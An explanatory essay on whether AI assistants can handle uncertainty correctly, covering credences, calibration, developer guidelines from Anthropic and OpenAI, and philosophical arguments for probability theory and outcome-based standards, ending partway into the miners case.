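# Can an AI System Handle Uncertainty Correctly, or Only as Well as the Available Methods Allow?

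## What it would mean to handle uncertainty correctly

Uncertainty means having to judge or act without knowing all the relevant facts. Probability theory provides a way to express degrees of confidence, decision theory provides rules for acting on them, and forecasters can score a stated probability once the outcome is known. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now ask these systems, in published documents, to handle uncertainty well. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about what that involves. Some hold that probability theory and the theory of rational choice determine one correct way to do it. Others judge a system by its results, by whether claims it rates 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time, or by whether it uses the best method that its time and hardware permit.

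Suppose a user asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. The assistant says it is 70% sure they are. The user takes both and falls ill because the medicines interact.

The bad result alone is weak evidence of a mistake, since a 70% chance of safety leaves a 30% chance of harm even when everyone has reasoned well. The user may still have chosen badly if 70% was a fair figure, because few people would accept a three in ten chance of a harmful interaction when they could call a pharmacist. The assistant also chose to answer when it could have looked the pair up or sent the user to someone who knew. If only half of the claims that the assistant rates at 70% are true, it overstates its confidence, though a single case can't show this. One can also assess how the assistant arrived at 70%. It may have weighed published reports on the two drugs, or it may have produced a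 figure that often follows such questions in its training text.

Had the medicines turned out harmless, the result would have been good and the choice just as rash.

### The basic terms

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, written as a number from 0 to 1. The assistant's credence that the medicines are safe together is 0.7. In *Can machines be uncertain?* (2026), the philosopher Luis Rosa ascribes such states to AI systems based on how they process information and behave, without first settling whether they have minds or consciousness. But he requires the number to affect the system's other answers. A system that stores 0.9 for a claim should produce 0.1 when asked about the claim's negation. If it produces 1, the stored 0.9 was not a state of uncertainty.

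Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. An assistant with a credence of 0.7 in "safe" should have 0.3 in "unsafe". If it had 0.5 in "unsafe", it would be incoherent, because exactly one of them must be true and the two credences add up to 1.2. Similarly, in Rosa's example, a system with credences of 0.9 and 0.8 in two independent claims should have a credence of 0.72 that both are true. Coherence doesn't determine whether 0.7 was a sensible credence to begin with, since an assistant with 0.01 in "safe" and 0.99 in "unsafe" would be equally coherent.

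The prior is the set of credences a reasoner holds before seeing the evidence in question. Conditionalization is the rule that sets the new credences equal to the old ones conditional on what the reasoner has learned. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.9 that a pair of common medicines is safe, including 0.14 that it is safe and carries a warning in a drug database. It also gives 0.06 to the pair's being unsafe and carrying a warning. The assistant then checks the database and finds a warning. The two remaining possibilities had a total prior credence of 0.20, so the new credence in safety is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.7. An assistant with a different prior could apply the same rule to the same warning and reach a different credence.

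Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose relief from both medicines has a value of 10, a harmful interaction −100, and a call to the pharmacist 5 whatever the answer. At a credence in safety of 0.7, taking both has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23, so calling is much better. The credence would have to exceed about 0.95 before taking both became the better option. But if the worst outcome were some drowsiness, valued at −2, taking both would be better even at 0.7, by 6.4 to 5, so the right choice depends on the stakes as well as the probability.

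For stated probabilities there are two measures. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of claims given 70%, about 70% are true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. The assistant's 0.7 earns (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 in the case as told, and would have earned (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 had the medicines been safe. (The Brier score is one of the proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability it actually holds.)

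### What "best" depends on

Anyone who calls a way of handling uncertainty the best one relies on a ranking, which determines what counts as better, and an option set, which determines what counts as possible, often without stating either. This distinction is adapted from an argument about ideal standards by the philosopher Jennifer Carr.

The figures below are invented, but they show how much turns on it. Three methods could answer questions like the one about the medicines.

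| Method | Time per question | Brier score | Users harmed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of the evidence on the pair | One week | 0.05 | 4 |
| Database lookup, probability stated as found | Ten seconds | 0.12 | 9 |
| Database lookup, safety understated and doubtful cases sent to a pharmacist | Ten seconds | 0.15 | 3 |

If we rank the three methods by Brier score and allow a week, the full review is best. If we still rank by Brier score but allow only ten seconds, the plain lookup is best. If we rank by harm instead, the cautious lookup is best under either time limit, even though its stated probabilities are the least accurate of the three.

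Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table even if one calls the full review "correct" and the other calls the cautious lookup "the most effective available". They may be ranking the methods differently, considering different sets of options, or both, and settling one difference doesn't settle the other. For instance, showing that no assistant can spend a week on each question doesn't settle whether methods should be ranked by accuracy or by harm. The two phrases refer to the same method only when both people use the same ranking and the system can run the method ranked best overall.

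### Three questions about the goal

According to Rosa, the basic goal is for AI systems to be uncertain when, and only when, they should be. A system should neither jump to conclusions nor stay in doubt about matters it has enough information to settle.

This rests on a distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which lies in the information a system has, and subjective uncertainty, which lies in the system's own stance. Rosa imagines being fully certain that intelligent aliens live on some distant planet while all his evidence leaves the matter open, which is epistemic uncertainty without subjective uncertainty. He also imagines the reverse, doubting that he can learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that he can. An assistant that had conflicting reports on the two medicines and flatly declared them safe would be in the first situation.

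He allows two reasons for remaining uncertain. The evidence may leave the question open, or too much may be at stake in making up one's mind either way. One reason can apply without the other. If the evidence makes it 0.97 probable that the medicines are safe, the question is nearly settled, but a user with a weak heart might still want the assistant to treat it as open. One reply is that the stakes should affect the choice but never the credence. The "should" in Rosa's formula allows both readings, and much of the disagreement between the standards is about how to specify it.

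A numerical standard also cannot cover all uncertainty, because it applies only when there are claims to assign credences to. Rosa gives the example of Maria, a pupil who understands the question of which planet in the solar system is the largest but has not yet heard of any of the planets. She is uncertain about the answer, but she has no credence in "Mercury is the largest" or "Venus is the largest" because she cannot yet think those thoughts.

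People who argue over "correct" handling of uncertainty are often answering different questions: whether the goal is well defined, whether a system can attain it, and whether anyone can test that it has.

The standard "have the credence that the evidence supports" is well defined only if the evidence supports one particular credence, and philosophers dispute that. "Have coherent credences in everything" is well defined, but a system may have no practical way to meet it, because it would have to work out the logical relations among millions of claims. "Be calibrated in what you tell users about medicines" is fairly clear once someone specifies which claims count, and a system might well achieve it. Calibration would be hard to test, though, because users who fall ill may report back, while most of those who come to no harm never do.

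### What the developers ask for

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have. The document lists being "calibrated" as a component of honesty. Claude's uncertainty should fit the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should acknowledge what it does not know and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty.

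The entry contains two demands. The model's confidence should fit its evidence, and its words should fit its confidence. Neither demand is calibration in the statistician's sense. An assistant that holds a credence of 0.7 and reports 70% fully meets the second demand, even if only half of its 70% claims are true. Meeting the first might also produce good calibration, but that depends on what "sound reasoning" means. Anthropic leaves this to the model's judgment, in keeping with its stated preference for cultivating judgment over laying down strict rules.

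OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists honesty and transparency among its five organizing values, meaning that models should be open about what they know and do not know. An earlier revision, in August, had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style in October because it thought the form of an answer should follow each user's preferences. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text close to the old in philosophy and in practice, though this judgment was about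 the document as a whole, not its treatment of uncertainty.

The 27 October 2025 version of the Spec, three revisions before the current one, describes the aim more fully in a separate section on uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025), though the current Spec may not keep all of its wording. As a rule of thumb, the model was to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does, and to give more explicit warnings as the doubt and the possible damage grew. The document included wrong medication dosages among its examples of damaging errors. If shown a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the model was to ask for the name of the medicine rather than guess that it was ibuprofen.

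Anthropic ties what the model says to how confident it is, whereas OpenAI's 2025 rule ties it to the effect on the user. The same section also contained a ranking in the sense described above, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is reasonable, but it does not determine what an assistant with a credence of 0.7 should do. If the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, answering confidently has an expected utility of 0.8, hedging 0.4 and silence 0, so the assistant should answer confidently. If the two wrong answers are instead worth −3 and −6, the order is the same, but answering confidently has an expected utility of −0.4 and hedging −0.2, so the assistant should not answer. The right choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which is presumably why OpenAI also told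 the model to consider the consequences of error.

In the worked examples, the right response depended on the options available to the model. One example concerned MD5 hashes, short fingerprints that a standard program computes from any piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, and OpenAI accepted a model's recalling it from memory. For "gremlin", whose hash the model had not memorized, the right response was to say it was unsure and recommend a tool for computing the hash. A model that could run the tool itself would have a better option than either.

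The 2025 text also told models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them, and to prefer phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". Under that guidance, the assistant in the medicines case should have said "70%" only if asked. This makes testing harder, because nobody can compute a Brier score for "I think" without first deciding what probability it stands for.

Both companies distinguish between how they want their models to behave and how the models behave now. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution, and CNA reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision. OpenAI's March post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what the models do. The post lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the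 behaviours that often need different training techniques and fail in different ways.

OpenAI tests whether its models comply with the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking uses a rubric to grade each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur in real use. Calibration is also hard to measure with this set, because it averages between two and three prompts per clause and the grader judges one response at a time. This can show whether a model hedged where OpenAI wanted a hedge, but finding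 out whether seven in ten of its 70% claims are true requires collecting many such claims and checking each against the facts.

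## The view that there is one correct way: probability theory and expected utility

Under the most demanding standard, there is one correct way to handle uncertainty. A reasoner should have coherent credences, revise them by conditionalization, and choose the act with the highest expected utility. People who hold this view are usually called Bayesians, after Thomas Bayes. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, they treat these rules as requirements of rationality, not as a description of how people think. For a Bayesian, an assistant that breaks the rules has made a mistake even if nobody is harmed.

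The British statistician Dennis Lindley argued in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged AI researchers with the claim that probability can do better anything that other methods can do. He worked through examples against two rivals of the time, fuzzy logic (which deals in degrees of truth) and the theory of belief functions (which lets a reasoner leave part of its support uncommitted between possibilities).

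A rival to probability theory might go wrong by using a common fuzzy logic rule, which gives "A and B" the lower of the values of A and B. If a program used this rule for its credences and had 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, it would give 0.5 to the claim that it is both raining and not raining, whereas probability theory gives that claim 0.

Lindley claimed that credences must combine as probabilities do, and in a plenary address to a conference on teaching statistics he spoke of "the inevitability of probability" (Lindley, 1990). He also claimed that a system built on probability will do a given job better than one built on something else. The arguments below mostly bear on the claim about how credences must combine.

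### The betting argument

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 rather than 1. Frank Ramsey (1926) and Bruno de Finetti (1937) explained what is wrong with such credences by looking at the bets the reasoner would consider fair.

A reasoner with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather would consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays 1.00 if it stays dry. If it buys both for 1.20, exactly one pays out, so it loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. With credences of 0.4 and 0.4, the reasoner would instead sell both tickets for 0.80 and have to pay out 1.00.

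A lost bet is usually weak evidence of a mistake, for the same reason the illness was in the medicines case. But here the reasoner could have worked out the loss before placing either bet. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Hájek adds in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the bookmaker could be a fool or a well-wisher who found the right pair of bets by accident.

For every set of prices that breaks the laws of probability, there is a similar set of bets that guarantees a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that no such set of bets exists against coherent prices, which obey those laws. Hájek points out that without this second result, the argument would give no reason to obey the laws, because people who obeyed them might be just as vulnerable to a guaranteed loss.

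### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument scores the credences themselves, without involving money. If it rains, the reasoner's 0.6 in rain is off by 0.4 and its 0.6 in no rain is off by 0.6, so the summed squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two errors swap and the sum is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So the incoherent reasoner can know, before finding out whether it rains, that another pair of credences is closer to the truth.

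This doesn't make 0.5 and 0.5 the right credences. A reasoner with 0.7 in rain and 0.3 in no rain would score 0.18 if it rained and 0.98 if it didn't, so it would do better than a reasoner with 0.5 and 0.5 if it rained and worse if it didn't. No coherent pair of credences scores better than another coherent pair whether or not it rains.

A graph shows why, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible outcomes, rain and no rain. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it, such as from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5), brings the reasoner closer to both ends. De Finetti gave a proof of this kind, which Lindley thought the simplest because it needs only elementary Euclidean geometry.

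The philosopher James Joyce extended the argument in 1998 to a wider family of error measures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* recounts. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd and colleagues, 2007) then proved that, under a proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better in all cases. It also proved that no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in all cases. The proof covered a finite number of possible outcomes and scores that change smoothly with the forecast. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaced the smoothness requirement with a weaker condition and proved that this condition cannot be weakened further.

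The argument depends on how errors are scored. If we add up the plain differences instead of their squares, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 whatever the weather. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 also score 1.0, so the incoherent reasoner does no worse. Defenders of the argument reply that plain differences are a bad measure because they reward exaggeration. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in a claim would expect an error of 0.42 from stating 0.7, but only 0.30 from stating 1. This is a good reason to require proper scoring rules, but requiring them builds part of the conclusion into the premises, because under a proper rule, by definition, anyone with coherent credences expects to do best by keeping them.

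### The theorems of Cox, Savage and Wald

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox published a theorem about reasoners that rate claims with numbers on any scale. Vaden Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* quotes the philosopher Mark Colyvan's list of the theorem's assumptions: each belief is a real number, the belief in "not P" depends only on the belief in P, and the belief in "P and Q" depends only on the belief in Q and the belief in P given Q. Cox concluded that the numbers on any such scale can be relabeled so that they obey the laws of probability. A system that rated claims from −10 to 10 would still be using probabilities if its numbers could be relabeled this way.

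Much of the case for probability theory rests on the requirement that a reasoner combining three claims should reach the same answer whether it joins the first two or the last two first. This requirement is hard to reject, and every smooth rule of combination that meets it is equivalent to multiplication on a suitably relabeled scale, which is how probabilities combine.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem assumes no numbers and derives a reasoner's credences from its choices. It assumes that the reasoner can rank any two acts and that its rankings are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The reasoner must also meet some further conditions, such as ignoring any outcome on which two acts agree when it compares them. According to Davis's summary in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the theorem then guarantees that there are probabilities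 and utilities for which the reasoner always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

Some conditions of this sort are easier to defend than others. A reasoner that violated transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with and less money. Continuity conditions have weaker support. According to Hájek, those in Ramsey's earlier theory of preference serve mainly to make the mathematics convenient by keeping utilities real numbers.

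Abraham Wald's complete class theorem of 1950 concerns methods for turning data into decisions. Given the possible states of the world, the loss from each decision in each state, and the chances of seeing various data in each state, we can calculate a method's average loss in every state. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. As Lindley (1990) describes the result in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, Wald proved that the admissible methods are essentially those a Bayesian would use with some prior. An engineer who avoids inadmissible methods will therefore choose one that a Bayesian with some prior would use, even if the engineer never mentions credences.

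The theorem doesn't determine which prior a Bayesian should use. Lindley thought that Wald had also left out the question of whether a reasoner's solutions to separate problems fit together. In an example with invented figures, an assistant checks pairs of medicines for safety, half in a thin database and half in a rich one, and accepts false alarms on 5% of safe pairs in each. It then misses 40% of harmful pairs with the thin database and 2% with the rich one, an average of 21%. Suppose that allowing 6% false alarms with the thin database would lower its misses to 36%, while allowing only 4% with the rich one would raise its misses to 3%. False alarms would still average 5%, but misses would average 19.5%, so the assistant misses more harmful pairs than necessary by using 5% in both databases. A Bayesian avoids this because its prior and its losses fix one rate of exchange between false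 alarms and misses, which it applies to every problem.

Lindley also noticed a gap in Wald's starting point, writing that nobody had satisfactorily explained what a loss function is or why only the average loss should count. Savage's theorem offers an explanation by deriving both the values and the averaging from preferences, but only for a reasoner whose preferences meet all of Savage's conditions.

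### The argument for conditionalization

The rules so far have covered credences held at a single time. The philosopher David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalization, which the medicines example can illustrate. The assistant began with a credence of 0.20 in finding a warning and 0.14 in finding one about a safe pair, and conditionalization took its credence in safety to 0.7. Suppose the assistant instead plans to drop its credence in safety to 0.5 if it finds a warning. A bookmaker who knows of the plan sells the assistant three tickets at prices the assistant considers fair.

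| The ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| 1.00 if there is a warning and the pair is safe | 0.14 |
| 0.70 if there is no warning | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 |
| 0.20 if there is a warning | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

The assistant has paid 0.74. If it finds no warning, it collects 0.70. If it finds one, it collects 0.20 and sells the ticket on safety back to the bookmaker for 0.50, which it now considers a fair price, for a total of 0.70. Either way, it loses 0.04. If it had planned to move to 0.7 instead, the same tickets would have lost it 0.04 without a warning and earned it 0.16 with one, which is a fair gamble at its own odds.

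The bookmaker has to know the plan at the start to set the prices. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen saw that the bookmaker can't do this with an assistant that has no plan and simply finds itself at 0.5 after reading the warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that Lewis's bets are an argument only against committing in advance to a different rule. David Christensen doubts that a clash between earlier and later credences has to be irrational. A bookmaker could also profit from a husband and wife who disagree, and neither of them need be unreasonable.

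Conditionalization also assumes that the reasoner becomes certain of what it has learned. If the database entry is a poor scan, the assistant may be only 0.8 sure that it contains a warning. Richard Jeffrey's generalization of the rule takes a weighted average over the two possibilities. The assistant's credence in safety was 0.7 given a warning and 0.95 given none, so its new credence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75.

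### Must a reasoner accept every bet?

The reasoner that assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain could decline to bet. It might also profit from its incoherence. If someone offers to buy both tickets from it at 0.60 each, it takes in 1.20 and pays out 1.00. Hájek answers the second point by noting that reasoners accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent reasoner that assigns 0.5 to each would also sell both tickets at 0.60, so incoherence allows no gain that a coherent reasoner would miss.

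Another difficulty is how to price several bets together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates the premise that a credence fixes the fair price of one bet from the premise that a fair price for several bets is the sum of their prices. The second premise can be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has four dollars and needs two for the bus. They might risk two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to make both, because losing both would mean walking home. Stating the prizes in utilities instead of dollars removes this difficulty, but it requires assuming that the utilities can be added together.

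A more recent objection uses expected utility against the betting argument. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses the complaint that a reasoner should pay whatever price maximizes its expected utility, and that this often differs from its credence. Our reasoner has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, so if it buys the ticket on rain at a price x, it gives weight 0.6 both to gaining 1 − x and to losing x. Its expected utility is 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x = 0.6 − 1.2x, which is negative at any price above 0.50. It would therefore pay at most 0.50 for each ticket and lose nothing on the pair. One of Pettigrew's replies is to permit any price that the simple rule allows. The reasoner may then still pay 1.20 for the pair, though it need not, and the argument works only if being permitted to take a certain loss already counts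 as a defect.

Ramsey's own reading avoids most of this trouble because it uses the bets only to illustrate an inconsistency. Owning a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain amounts to owning 1.00. A reasoner that values the two tickets at 1.20 in total, but values 1.00 at 1.00, has put two values on the same thing, so its choice depends on how somebody describes the offer. This is a defect even if the reasoner never places a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this version of the argument defensible given substantial assumptions about how credences bear on choices, but rejects the version on which incoherence is bad because it loses money.

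The reasoner isn't always to blame for the inconsistency. Fermat's Last Theorem is a mathematical truth, so on a strict reading of the laws of probability, anyone with a credence below 1 in it is incoherent, including someone who has never heard that it has been proved. Hájek takes the argument to concern ideal reasoners who know all of logic. Whether a limited reasoner should come as close to them as it can is a separate dispute.

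### Must it have a number for every claim and rank every pair of acts?

In Luis Rosa's example, a pupil named Maria has not heard of the planets, so she has no credence in "Venus is the largest". Even a reasoner that understands a claim may have no exact credence in it. Patrick Suppes wrote in *The measurement of belief* that nearly everyone who has thought about measuring beliefs is somewhat uneasy about always asking for the next decimal place. Davis suspects that many exact credences exist only because somebody asked for them. Subjects in an experiment will give a number between 0 and 1 when asked, but the number changes with the way they are asked.

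Philosophers and engineers who share this unease have a worked-out alternative in the theory of upper and lower probabilities. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) compared ordinary probabilities with three rivals and gave this theory the most attention. Suppose a reasoner will pay up to 0.4 for the ticket on rain and will sell it for 0.6 or more, and treats the ticket on no rain the same way. It pays at most 0.80 for the pair and sells the pair for at least 1.20, so nobody can trap it in a sure loss. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, it neither buys nor sells. The betting argument excluded this reasoner from the start by assuming that the highest buying price equals the lowest selling price.

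The drawback of using a range of probabilities is that it sometimes doesn't settle which option is better. Suppose an assistant's credence in safety ran from 0.9 to 0.98, and taking both medicines became the better option at about 0.95. Expected utility would favor taking both at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the assistant would need a further rule, such as preferring the option with the better worst case. Lindley conceded in the Wald lectures that the difficulty of assessing probabilities was the most important objection to his view. His answer was that people should learn to measure them better.

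Savage's theorem places a similar requirement on preferences, since the reasoner must rank any two acts. People often can't do this. Someone choosing between a drug that dulls pain and one that leaves the mind clear may find that neither is better. They may not consider the drugs equally good either, because then a one-dollar discount on the painkiller would make them prefer it, and usually it doesn't. No single utility for each drug can represent this person's preferences, because with equal utilities they would prefer the discounted painkiller, and with unequal utilities they would have preferred one drug from the start. Unless it is irrational to leave a pair of options unranked, Savage's conclusion doesn't apply to them.

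### A tool or a law

Masrani, who works on machine learning, accepts the mathematics but denies that it determines how people should think. He finds probability useful for certain problems and says he uses it in his research and, loosely, at poker. He quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that rules for rational thought bind us just as physical laws do, such as the second law of thermodynamics, and he disputes this. Refusing to assume that faster-than-light travel is impossible doesn't make it possible, but Cox's theorem applies only to people who attach a number to each of their beliefs, and anyone can decline to do that. Masrani calls the premise that people have such numbers "the credence assumption" and thinks that the betting and accuracy arguments also fail without it.

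He adds that the supposed laws lead to paradoxes of their own. In the Pasadena game, the total of the weighted payoffs depends on the order in which they are added, so the game has no expected utility. For important decisions, he recommends talking to people, inventing new options, and exposing each idea to criticism.

Two of the replies that Masrani quotes are weaker than they look. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that people who don't assign probabilities are vulnerable to Dutch books and to the accuracy argument. But someone who assigns no probabilities has set no betting prices and has no squared error, so neither argument applies. A friend of Masrani's complains that without an explicit alternative, Masrani can endorse whatever he likes. Masrani answers that criticism from other people prevents this, and gives the example of a man who tells his family that he has taken up drink-driving.

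A better reply begins with Savage and Wald, who didn't assume credences, so the case for the rules doesn't rest on Cox alone. A user has to either take the two medicines or call the pharmacist, whether or not they have a number in mind, and taking them makes sense only if they are likely enough to be safe. Someone who makes many such choices, and treats the same risk as small in one and large in another, will often do worse than they could have done without giving anything up, like the assistant with its 5% rule. The rules can be called laws even though people can break them, just as a contradiction is a mistake even though the laws of logic don't stop anyone from making one. The paradoxes that trouble Masrani most, including the Pasadena game, involve infinitely many outcomes. They are a problem for a theory meant to cover every conceivable case, but they don't affect a choice about rain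 or medicines.

The reply also has limits, because one choice shows only whether a person treats a risk as above or below some threshold. Working out an exact credence in every claim from someone's behaviour requires the complete preferences that Savage assumed. Masrani therefore has good grounds to deny that a rational person must have a number for everything. His case is weaker for systems that state numbers. If an assistant tells one user it is 60% sure of rain and another that it is 60% sure of no rain, it has accepted the credence assumption for that claim, so both arguments apply to it in full.

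### What the rules leave open

The laws of probability are much too weak to end critical discussion, as Masrani fears a perfect decision rule would. Davis asks how strongly a reasoner should believe a conclusion given any selection from six pieces of evidence. There are 64 possible selections, counting the empty one, and the reasoner can assign any number between 0 and 1 to each without breaking a law. The laws forbid, for example, giving different credences to two statements that mean the same thing, or a higher credence to "A and B" than to A.

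Davis shows how little this settles by imagining two experiments. In one, people who know nothing about the Roman Catholic Church see photographs of priests, all men, and estimate the probability that all 400,000 priests are male. A sensible prior reserves some credence for the possibility that a rule excludes one sex. If it gives 0.1 to "all male" and 0.1 to "all female", and spreads the rest evenly over the proportions in between, eleven photographs raise the credence in "all male" to 0.6. In the other experiment, the photographs show baby boys born in Brazil last year, and the question is whether every baby born there was a boy. A more sensible prior here treats each birth as a separate coin toss, so eleven boys provide almost no evidence about the millions of other babies. Both priors are coherent, but a person who swapped them would take seriously, after a handful of photographs, the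 possibility that every baby born in Brazil last year was a boy, and would still doubt that all priests were men after seeing photographs of nearly all of them. Davis considers this far more irrational than an ordinary slip in combining probabilities, even though it breaks none of the laws of probability.

Davis also gives an example that bears on Lindley's claim about performance. An employer sets applicants an exam of ten questions, hires 90% of those who get at least five right, and rejects 90% of the others. A programmer who ignores probability writes the rule "five or more means hired" and correctly predicts nine decisions in ten. A colleague builds a general probabilistic model with 1,024 numbers to estimate, which would take about a million past cases. Another colleague attaches a probability of 0.9 to the simple rule. This last model is perfectly Bayesian and predicts exactly as well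 as the plain rule, and the theorems of Cox, Savage and Wald don't guarantee that it will do better. He does accept that someone with a well-founded probabilistic model will generally do better to follow the laws of probability than to manipulate the model's numbers in some other way.

Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, held that uncertainties can combine only according to the rules of probability. He also held that the probabilities are personal, and he never claimed that the rules would supply them. Two assistants that disagree sharply over the medicines can therefore both fully meet his standard, so a user deciding whether to take them needs some other reason to trust one assistant over the other.

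## The view that results are what counts

On the view that results are what counts, a way of handling uncertainty is good to the extent that it leads to decisions that turn out well. A user who asks about two medicines wants relief without harm, and cares about the assistant's credences only as a means to that. In the invented comparison of three methods, the cautious lookup was less accurate than the plain one but harmed fewer users, so a hospital would have good reason to choose it. If a rule of probability theory reliably led to more harm than a rival rule, the hospital would have the same reason to drop it. Parts of the case for probability theory also rest on results, since Wald compared methods by their average losses.

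Eliezer Yudkowsky put the view into a slogan in *Rationality is systematized winning* (2009). He argued that if people who seem irrational systematically and predictably do better, we should reconsider what counts as rational. The winning has to be systematic because a lottery winner has no method worth copying. Several readers objected that a rational agent can maximize only its expected performance, since its actual performance also depends on luck and on what it happens to know. In 2023, Yudkowsky said more carefully that a person's record of winning is a check on how rational they can claim to have been. A later essay, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, calls the slogan "a bit of a trap", partly because people tend to shorten it to "rationality is winning".

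### The best act in fact

For a single decision, the view becomes a claim about what a person ought to do. Philosophers commonly distinguish two senses of "ought". *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) defines both and then criticizes them. In the objective sense, a person ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. In the evidence-relative sense, which the paper calls subjective, a person ought to do whatever is best in light of what they know at the time. The two medicines did interact, so the user objectively ought not to have taken them. That would still be true if every published report had found the pair safe.

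Objectivists, as Peter Graham defines them in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, think that an act's wrongness depends entirely on how the world is and not at all on how it seems to the person acting. G. E. Moore took this position in 1912, and Graham gives it a qualified defence. An objectivist can still think that things other than results matter, such as whether an act breaks a promise. Objective consequentialism adds that an act is wrong if another available act would have produced more value, so it comes closest to the view that results are what counts.

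In Graham's example, Gomez is looking for her wallet and Chen can help by turning on the light. The switch will also set off a bomb and kill twenty people, but all Chen's evidence indicates that it only works the light. Many people think she does nothing wrong if she flips it. Graham answers that objectivists can call this blameless wrongdoing, like walking off with someone else's jacket because it looks exactly like your own. Chen would even deserve blame for leaving the light off, since as far as she knew she would be refusing to help for no reason. Likewise, an objectivist can say that the user was wrong to take the medicines without accusing anyone of carelessness.

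Critics also complain that nobody can follow a rule that depends on unknown facts. Graham replies by comparing objectivism to hedonism, the theory that people's well-being consists in their pleasures and pains. A selfish person who accepts hedonism can estimate the pleasure and pain each option might bring, then use a decision theory to choose one. Hedonism has then guided the choice even though it doesn't mention evidence, and Graham thinks an objective moral theory could guide choices in the same way. A critic might object that the choice also depended on the decision theory, but Graham points out that people need deductive reasoning to get a recommendation from any moral theory.

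### The miners

In 1980, Donald Regan published a case that challenges objectivism. Derek Parfit turned it into a story about miners, and Kolodny and MacFarlane made that version widely known. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. A flood is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other and drowns anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

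| Act | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

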